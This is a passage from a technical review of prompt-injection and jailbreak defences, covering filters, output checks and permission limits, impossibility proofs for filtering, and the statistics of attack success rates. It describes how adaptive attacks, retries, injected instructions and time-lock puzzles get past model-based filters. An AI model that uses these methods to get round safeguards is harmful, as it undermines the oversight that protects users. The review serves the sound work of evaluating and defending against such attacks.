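A filter built on a language model can also be manipulated by an injection, because it processes the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested this with injections designed to stop DataFilter from filtering or to pass off the injected instruction as clean data. These succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. They also obtained results for the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had used. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The last column comes from a separate AgentDojo run, in which the undefended agent completed somewhat fewer tasks, so the set-up may have differed.

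| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Strongest static attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter has the best security figures in both tests and reduces usefulness very little. Injections written by hand get past it 1 per cent of the time or less, but an adaptive attacker succeeds 83 per cent of the time. The difference is due to the attacker's ability to adapt.

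Wang and colleagues acknowledge the failure and recommend DataFilter as a practical measure for the short and medium term. That seems reasonable for an application where most attacks are copied, because the filter adds less than a cent and under a second per task. They also released the trained filter, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy.

Hiding untrusted data from the checker reduces this problem but may not remove it. The user instruction classifier still reads the main model's tool call, and an injection could make the main model write one that misleads the classifier. Shi and colleagues raise the possibility of such an attack, which would have to fool both models, but didn't build one.

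### Retrying

An attacker who retries gets both another attempt and feedback from the filter. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tried to separate these two benefits. The study tested jailbreaks, not indirect injections, on two small open-weight models. Its defence marks off the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the same model reread its response in a fresh context. If the model judges the response harmful, the software replaces it with a refusal.

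One study compared a fixed set of 300 prompts with an attacking model that had ten attempts at each of the same 300 goals. Across four set-ups on each model, the attack success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher with the attacking model. The 40-point increase was on an undefended model, so the range doesn't describe defences alone. Against the layered defence, the success rate rose from 9.7 to 45.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.0 to 11.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

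In a repeat of the Qwen attack on 100 of the goals, the attacker was shown only that each attempt had failed, not the replies. Against the layered defence, the fixed prompts had succeeded on 11 goals. The attacker succeeded on 41 without seeing replies and on 48 with them. Most of the rise therefore came from repeated attempts, and the extra seven could be chance. The attacking model had only 7 billion weights, and a more capable one might make better use of refusals. Still, the result suggests that making refusals vaguer would protect less than limiting attempts, at least against an attacker who has no private copy of the system to practise on.

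In the same study, checking the model's output worked better than screening prompts. An earlier design used a classifier to decide which prompts needed the defence. It missed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. On Qwen's fixed prompts, 18.3 per cent of attacks got past the two input measures together, and adding the output check reduced this to 9.7 per cent. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the check's fresh context, which doesn't contain the attacker's text. The full defence also refused more harmless requests, with false refusals rising from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. People had written these harmless requests to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

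### Proofs that filtering must fail

Two papers go further and argue that some kinds of filtering can't work, however well it is engineered. Both prove real results, but those results depend heavily on the papers' assumptions.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper $D$ that rewrites every prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt $x$ has a harm score $f(x)$ and is safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. They prove that $D$ cannot have all three of these properties:

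- Safe prompts pass through unchanged, so $D(x) = x$ whenever $f(x) < \tau$.
- Similar prompts get similar rewrites, which in mathematical terms means that $D$ is continuous.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for all $x$.

To see why, we can treat the prompts as numbers from 0 to 1, where those below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. The general proof, which a computer has checked, uses the same argument for any space of prompts that is all in one piece.

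Letting through a prompt exactly on the borderline is a minor failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that the harm score rises faster in some direction than the wrapper can lower it. The theorem also doesn't cover most of the filters described above. The paper explicitly excludes classifiers that block prompts, output checks and changes to the model's training. Rewriting filters such as DataFilter are the closest match, but continuity is a doubtful assumption even for them, because text is made of discrete tokens and deleting a sentence changes it abruptly.

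For finite sets of prompts, where continuity plays no part, they prove that a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. They present this as a loss of information, but an injection filter should do exactly this, since an email should come out the same with or without the planted sentence.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on cryptography. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver has to compute

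$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must square $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and extra processors don't help. The maker knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With toy numbers, let $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 3$ and $t = 10$. The solver squares ten times. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, keeps the remainder 4, and computes $3^4 = 81$, which leaves 4 on division by 77. The solver arrives at 4 as well, after more work.

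In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful request in a prompt that otherwise looks harmless. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which is fairly safe. It also requires a model built to find and solve these puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived. They nevertheless conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, although they proved only that some models exist that no fast filter can protect. The model behind a particular email assistant may not be one of them. Still, a filter much weaker than the model will miss anything that only the model can work out, and developers usually want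 filters to be small and fast.

Their theorem on output filters holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the output, and they note that filtering is trivial when it is easy to recognise.

### Two more favourable results

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for usually testing jailbreaks on models without the filters that companies add. They ran nine published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests, with filters on both input and output, and found that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, at most 9 per cent of attempts on any of five open-weight models went undetected. OpenAI's moderation service missed up to 81 per cent with some methods.

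This is good evidence that success rates measured on a bare model overstate what an attacker with off-the-shelf jailbreaks can do to a finished product. It is weaker evidence about optimised injections. These jailbreaks were designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to avoid filters, so this was close to a static test of the filters. A developer also has to choose filters before the attack arrives, and running all of them would combine their false alarms. Most importantly, a filter can check for the objectionable request in a jailbreak, but an indirect injection may not contain one.

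The other favourable result comes from the April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, in which the attacker was a user trying to extract three planted secrets from a chatbot's instructions. A check in application code blocked any response that contained text from those instructions, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. An input filter that combined a list of forbidden patterns with a model-based classifier was the first of the defences to fail, after 39 rounds of ten attacks. The explanation offered is convincing: an output check only has to look for the password itself, whereas an input filter has to recognise endless ways of asking for it.

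The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counted leaks in nearly the same way as the filter blocked them. A response counted as a leak if it contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions, and the filter had already removed almost every such response. The paper acknowledges that both the filter and the scoring would have missed a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The total number of attacks is also unclear, since the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

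The study did not test indirect injection either, and its result doesn't carry over to it. With the café note, for example, the summary ends by recommending a café and contains no secret for the code to match.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Program code can also limit an agent's permissions, so that a successful injection does less harm. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats the model as untrusted and relies on the surrounding system for security. Tool Filter is a simpler design in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. For the inbox summary, it would pick only the tool that reads email, so the agent would have no tool for carrying out an injected instruction to forward the messages.

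In Wang and colleagues' static tests on AgentDojo, Tool Filter cut the strongest attack's success rate from 42.5 to 6.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4 to 68.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues suggest combining CaMeL with a model trained to resist injection. The café note is a good reason to do this. Its instruction needs no extra tool and sends no data anywhere, so restricting the agent's permissions would not keep the recommendation out of the summary.

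## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose two testers send the café note to an assistant that can only read email. One counts only unauthorised tool calls and reports an attack success rate of zero. The other checks the summaries for the recommendation and reports 60 per cent. Both counted correctly, but they used the same name for different measurements. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain when two such rates can be meaningfully compared. Their running example is jailbreaking, but most of the argument also applies to injection.

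### The probability behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a clinical trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40 per cent on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they are estimates of what will happen to other patients. An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. The probability it estimates is

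$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(R_g) = 1\,\right]$$

Here $g$ is a goal drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of goals that attackers might have. $R_g$ is what the system does when an attacker pursues that goal under stated conditions, which cover the attacker's access, knowledge and maximum number of attempts. The success criterion $s$ equals 1 if the result counts as a success and 0 otherwise. For a protected model, $\alpha$ is the residual susceptibility defined earlier. $\alpha$ has no definite value until someone specifies the criterion, the goals and the conditions.

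Testers can't observe $\alpha$ directly, so they estimate it with the attack success rate (ASR), using a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of goals in place of the distribution.

A goal in a jailbreak is a single harmful request, while a goal in an indirect injection pairs what the user asked for with what the attacker wants. AgentDojo has 949 such pairs, according to Chen and colleagues. The pairing matters because an attacker's instruction is easier to disguise as a step in some tasks than in others. The conditions also need more detail than in a jailbreak, including where the planted text appears, whether the attacker knows the user's request, and which tools and filters are in place.

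The mix of goals can change the attack success rate even when the model and attacker stay the same. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of injection tests for web agents, an adaptive attacker achieved 40.57 per cent of the goals that only required Claude Sonnet 5 to give a certain answer, but 7.90 per cent of those that required it to change something in an application. The overall rate was 30.66 per cent because about 70 per cent of the goals were of the easier kind. An even mix would have given about 24 per cent.

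A different success criterion can change the rate even more. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in copies of a coding site and a discussion forum. Agents started on the attacker's task between 16 and 86 per cent of the time, but completed it between 0 and 17 per cent of the time. The lower figures partly reflect limited ability, since many of these agents were not capable enough to finish. A better model might finish more often without being any more likely to start. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that the gap persists with newer models, which were diverted up to 52.8 per cent of the time but completed the attacker's task at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

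An attack success rate depends on test conditions that a reader might not think of as part of the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default system message. The records showed that the agent had often put off a financial action because some details were missing, so the main tests used a system message telling it that it had enough information to act. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that one benchmark forced the attacker's tools into the set the agent had selected, then counted any use of them as a success. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the rate fell from about 70 to 9.25 per cent. The higher figure describes an attacker who can control which tools an agent has, which planting text in an email does not allow.

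### Two requirements for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The probabilities being estimated must be of the same kind, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its own probability. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, no matter how many patients it had. If it used three-year survival for both drugs but missed some of the deaths, it would fail the second.

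Running the same procedure on two systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a newer model's training data, the benchmark no longer measures the same ability in that model. Replaying old triggers on a model that has trained on them causes the same problem. A valid comparison also doesn't require identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different material in English and French. By the same reasoning, an adaptive attacker can use different triggers against two models, and the attack success rates remain comparable if the criterion, the goals and the attacker's resources are the same.

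Many comparisons of attack success rates are incoherent because the term doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. In the public competition with 464 participants, the rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent were shares of attempts. The search attack's 96 per cent against Meta SecAlign was a share of goals, with up to 800 tries at each, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless.

Rates also differ in whether the attacker has to use one trigger for every goal. If $s(t, g)$ is 1 when trigger $t$ achieves goal $g$, then for any set of triggers $T$

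$$\max_{t \in T} \mathbb{E}_g\left[s(t,g)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_{t \in T} s(t,g)\right]$$

When an attacker has several triggers, the attack success rate can mean the success rate of the best single trigger or the success rate when the attacker chooses the best trigger for each goal. If three triggers each work on a different third of the goals, the first rate is 33 per cent and the second is 100 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for the first and others use it for the second. Either rate also depends on whether the attacker tuned the triggers on the test goals, because triggers chosen for their success on those goals will usually do worse on new ones.

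### One try or hundreds

Repetition can turn a rare failure into a near certainty. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 392 of them all fail is $0.99^{392}$, or about 2 per cent. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison between GCG and a jailbreak by Huang and colleagues, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings the software uses to pick tokens. On a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their method and 31 per cent for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Their method collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose one of these for the judge. GCG optimised its string for 500 steps but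 got only one response to the final string. The 89 per cent is therefore roughly the chance that the best of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31 per cent is the chance that a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from different steps of its search. They don't show that GCG would then do better, but the published figures don't establish that Huang and colleagues' method is more effective.

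They also repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. On the 13-billion-weight model, the single-try rate stayed near 20 per cent at nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The best-of-49 rate rose because, although a higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests, it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance often produces a success in 49 tries.

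In another test, they sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-weight version of the model. After 50 tries each, 83 per cent of the requests had succeeded at least once. The requests came from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, in which the best method reached 88 per cent on this model with about 50 tries and most of the others reached less than 60 per cent. As a baseline, that comparison included the plain requests with only one try each, and 31 per cent succeeded. The two studies used different judges, so the 83 and 88 per cent are not strictly comparable. The resampling test also used a very high temperature, 2.0, so a judge might mistake some of the resulting text for a harmful answer.

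Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a more usual temperature of 0.8. None of their 50 plain requests succeeded against the 7-billion-weight model on a single try, whichever of three judges they used. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100 per cent with a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, 80 per cent with a trained classifier and 50 per cent with a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. An informal check by hand gave about 42 per cent. Repetition therefore does raise the success rate substantially, but judge error accounts for a good deal of the highest figures.

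More tries can also change which model looks safer against injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 0.59 per cent of tasks against Kimi K2 and 2.05 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. With up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, the rates rose to 95.41 per cent for Kimi K2 and 30.66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer relying on the single-try figures would have picked Kimi K2, which was much easier to hijack with adaptive attacks. The attacker revised its injections as well as repeating them, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole change.

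### Equal averages, unequal risks

Two models with the same single-try ASR can have very different many-try rates, even if the tries are independent. Suppose both have a single-try ASR of 5 per cent. Against model A, each try has a 5 per cent chance of success, whatever the goal. Against model B, every try succeeds for 5 per cent of the goals and no try succeeds for the rest. After 50 tries at each goal, model A's rate is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent, while model B's is still 5 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts would help model A a great deal but wouldn't help model B, whose developer would do better to find the few goals that always work and block them.

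In general, if $\theta_g$ is the chance of success per try on goal $g$, the rate after $N$ independent tries is

$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - \mathbb{E}_g\left[(1-\theta_g)^N\right]$$

Using the average chance as $\theta$ in $1-(1-\theta)^N$ gives the correct rate if every goal has the same chance. If the chances differ, it overstates the rate for any $N$ above 1, as it would for model B.

Real models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called $a$ and $b$. For large $N$ this gives

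$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The parameter $a$ controls how quickly the attacker works through the remaining goals. If $a$ is 0.5, four times as many tries will halve the share of goals not yet achieved. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 9.5$, the average single-try chance is again 5 per cent, and the exact rate after 50 tries is about 60 per cent.

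Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict jailbreak rates after 1,000 tries. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to a prompt has a lower success rate than a more elaborate attack at first, but a higher one by the 15th try.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once can depend on whether they repeat one prompt or try new ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested injections on a very small Qwen model. It estimates a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one of ten new prompts succeeds, compared with 93.6 per cent for ten repeats of the same prompt. Repetition may do worse because the attacker may have picked a prompt that rarely works. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

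None of these formulas applies to an adaptive attacker, whose tries are not independent, so the tester has to run the attack and record how the success rate grows with the number of tries. A final rate alone can hide large differences in effort. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which teams attacked an email assistant, teams that got past a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. For a language-model judge used as a filter, the average was 506. The counts varied enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

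### Wrong goals and wrong verdicts

Even if two rates estimate the same kind of probability, either can be wrong. One possible cause is the list of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities among the 160 they had resampled. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers an acceptable question hasn't failed, so the 83 per cent partly reflects the choice of questions.

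Injection tests can have a similar fault. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a benchmark counted every use of some of the attacker's tools as a successful attack, although those tools did nothing harmful. Tests with harmless goals can measure whether a model obeys the wrong source, as Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini do, but not how much damage an attacker could do.

The other main cause is the judge. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, a share $\alpha$ of the goals are real successes, and the judge counts $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ of them. The other $1 - \alpha$ are failures, and the judge adds $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$ of those. The expected rate, meaning the average over many repetitions of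 the test, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, called C and D here, and a judge that is equally accurate on both. The true and false positive rates in the table follow from the other figures.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
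| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge scores attacks on 100 goals for each model. It counts 46 successes against model C, of which 38 are real, and 60 against model D, of which 45 are real. Model D looks considerably worse, but the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both models, which means that each had 50 real successes. Readers given only the judge's accuracy could not tell that the difference is false.

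Judges can be more accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, which reverses the order.

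False positives matter most for well-protected models. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures, the expected reported rate is about 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false. Repeated tries make the problem worse when one positive verdict is enough to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures would credit an attacker with about 39.5 per cent of goals after 50 tries, even if no try had worked, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

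*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison of jailbreak attacks in which one that samples many slightly altered versions of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The study also checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. That finding applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would probably have done better on a sample that included obvious refusals.

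Injection tests often use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent made a particular function call. A program applies its rule consistently, but the rule can be wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 attack runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7 per cent if any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, but 1.2 per cent if the details of the call also had to match the attacker's aim. The looser rule had a false positive rate of about 21 per cent because it counted agents that had ignored the injection and used the same tool for the user's task.

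Shaw also audited an existing benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 planted texts never reached the agent. The attack success rate against a small Llama model fell from 62.8 per cent in the original test to zero after Shaw fixed the delivery and the scoring. The corrected attacks were static, so this result doesn't show that the model is secure. The audit covered only one benchmark, so it can't establish how common such faults are.

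### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For model C this gives $(46-16)/(76-16)$, and for model D $(60-30)/(90-30)$. Both equal 50 per cent. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model judges. To estimate the TPR and FPR, people label a sample of results and the judge scores the same sample. The TPR is the share of human-labelled successes that the judge also counts as successes, and the FPR is the share of human-labelled failures that it counts as successes.

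*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes adjusting the pass mark as an alternative to correcting the rate. Suppose a developer will accept a true rate of at most 5 per cent, and the judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent. The equivalent limit on the reported rate is then $0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.05$, or 6.4 per cent. With either method, the tester still needs to allow for sampling error in the test and in the labelled sample.

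The correction is only as reliable as the labelled sample. If a tester measured the judge's errors on model C and used them to correct model D's rate, the result would be $(60-16)/(76-16)$, or about 73 per cent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) also warns that error rates measured on one unit can't correct a rate measured on another. For example, error rates for single responses can't directly correct a rate for goals with 50 tries each.

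A weak judge makes the corrected figure very uncertain, because dividing by a small $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ magnifies any error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the variance grows as one over the square of this difference, so, all else being equal, the margin of error is four times as wide with a difference of 0.2 as with 0.8. If the reported rate is lower than the estimated FPR, which can easily happen with a well-protected model, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. *Catching One in Five* concludes that when a judge reports no successes, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without separate human labels, because the judge may be missing the successes.

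A common shortcut is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This takes much less labelling, because only the responses that the judge flagged need labels. But the product equals $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$, so it removes false positives without restoring the successes that the judge missed. It would give 38 per cent for model C and 45 per cent for model D. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this method for a classifier that flags too much, but notes that it can't correct for the low and unstable recall (TPR) of the language-model judges it tested.

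### What to hold fixed and what to report

A comparison of two models should keep all other conditions the same, except for any triggers that an adaptive attacker fits to each model. A comparison of two defences should use the same underlying model. In either case, readers need the following details to tell what a rate measures. Most of these details appear in the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues or Nguyen and colleagues.

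| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The exact action or output that counts, and whether starting the attacker's task is enough |
| Goals | The pairs of user's task and attacker's task, how the tester chose them, and how the average weights them |
| Target | Model version, system message, sampling settings, tools and active filters |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge of the user's request and the defence, feedback after each try, and any tuning on the test goals |
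| Attempt budget | Tries per goal, parallel searches, stopping rule, and calls to other models |
| Counting rule | Share of attempts or of goals, and one trigger for all goals or a new one for each |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and error rates for each model and attack |

Giving two attacks the same number of tries doesn't fully equalise their budgets, because one may use far more computation per try or search from more starting points. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on the Vicuna model, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than that of a fixed story template. When they cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one and gave the template five tries instead of one, the template's success rate was 50 points higher.

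Testers should report a baseline that gets as many attempts as the attack. For a jailbreak, the baseline is the plain request, repeated that many times. For an injection, a reasonable equivalent is a plainly worded instruction in the same place as the attack text. Running the user's tasks with no injection is also useful, because any "successes" recorded then must be false positives.

A low attack success rate (ASR) is little evidence of security if the agent can't do ordinary work. One of the models that Shaw tested failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten simple tasks, so it could hardly have carried out an attacker's instruction either. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Studies should therefore report the share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without an attack, alongside every ASR.

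Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Correcting a rate afterwards is often impossible without detailed records. If testers record each attempt's outcome, goal and place in the sequence, other researchers can calculate the rate for a different number of attempts or apply a better judge to the same responses.

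## How many tests are needed, and what zero successes show

A model that resists every attack in a test may still have a true attack success rate above zero. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, with between 1 and 7 billion weights, on the same 94 hostile prompts. Four models failed on between 29 and 67 prompts each, and the other six didn't fail on any. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would resist all 94 prompts about 39 per cent of the time, so a result of zero failures doesn't rule out a 1 per cent failure rate.

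### An upper bound from a clean result

Suppose every attack in a test has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, and the results are independent. The chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$, which gets smaller as $p$ rises. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is nearly $-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

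For 94 prompts, the exact bound is 3.1 per cent, and the shortcut gives 3.2. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs does the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Zero successes in 520 give a bound of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true success rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 per cent of tests of that size would produce no successes. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this model's true rate is below the bound. A two-sided interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the bound for 94 prompts to 3.8 per cent, so a report should state which version it uses.

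The bound also depends on what the tester counted as a failed attack. In Jaiswal and colleagues' study, Phi-3 and Mistral often returned empty replies, which counted as safe. If half of a model's replies were empty, only 47 prompts would have tested its resistance, and the bound would be 6.2 per cent. A language model judged the replies, and people checked some of its verdicts. If the judge recognised only half of the successful attacks, the bound would double.

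Even a correct count limits the success rate only for attacks like those in the sample. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights was one of the six models that resisted all 94 prompts. Jaiswal and colleagues then gave it 73 jailbreak prompts, of which 36 succeeded and another 20 timed out. The bound of 3.1 per cent applied only to attacks like the first 94, so the two results are consistent. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights also resisted all 94 prompts, and none of the jailbreaks succeeded against it. However, it didn't complete a response to any of the 73, so the second zero is not evidence of resistance.

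An attacker who revises the prompts can widen the gap much further. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 5 of 1,024 tasks, or 0.49 per cent, which would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent. With up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, the success rate was 65.23 per cent. The large sample made the first estimate precise, but that estimate applies only to an attacker who never changes a failed injection.

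Kaur argues that zero successes in testing put no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts a model will receive in use. To see how much the two can differ, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

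### How large a test has to be

Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of tests needed to notice a failure rate of a given size:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 independent tests to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 2,995. Kaur examined eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are large enough for the 1 per cent rate, but none for the 0.1 per cent rate. A model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would show no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time.

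Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent (80 per cent power), a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model. That figure assumes a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a test for improvement only. Testing for a change in either direction takes 4,670 prompts per model.

The expected counts show why so many prompts are needed. With 3,679 prompts, one model should fail about 37 times and the other about 18. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of about 18 will usually stand out from chance variation. With 520 prompts, the expected counts are 5.2 and 2.6, and the standard deviation of the difference is 2.8, slightly more than the gap itself. In Kaur's simulations, a test of that size detected the improvement only 22.6 per cent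 of the time.

A clean result can also be useful evidence for choosing between two possible failure rates. Kaur compares how likely it would be at each rate:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Here $p_1$ is the higher rate and $p_0$ the lower one. For 520 prompts and rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.073, so zero successes are about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so they are only 1.3 times as likely.

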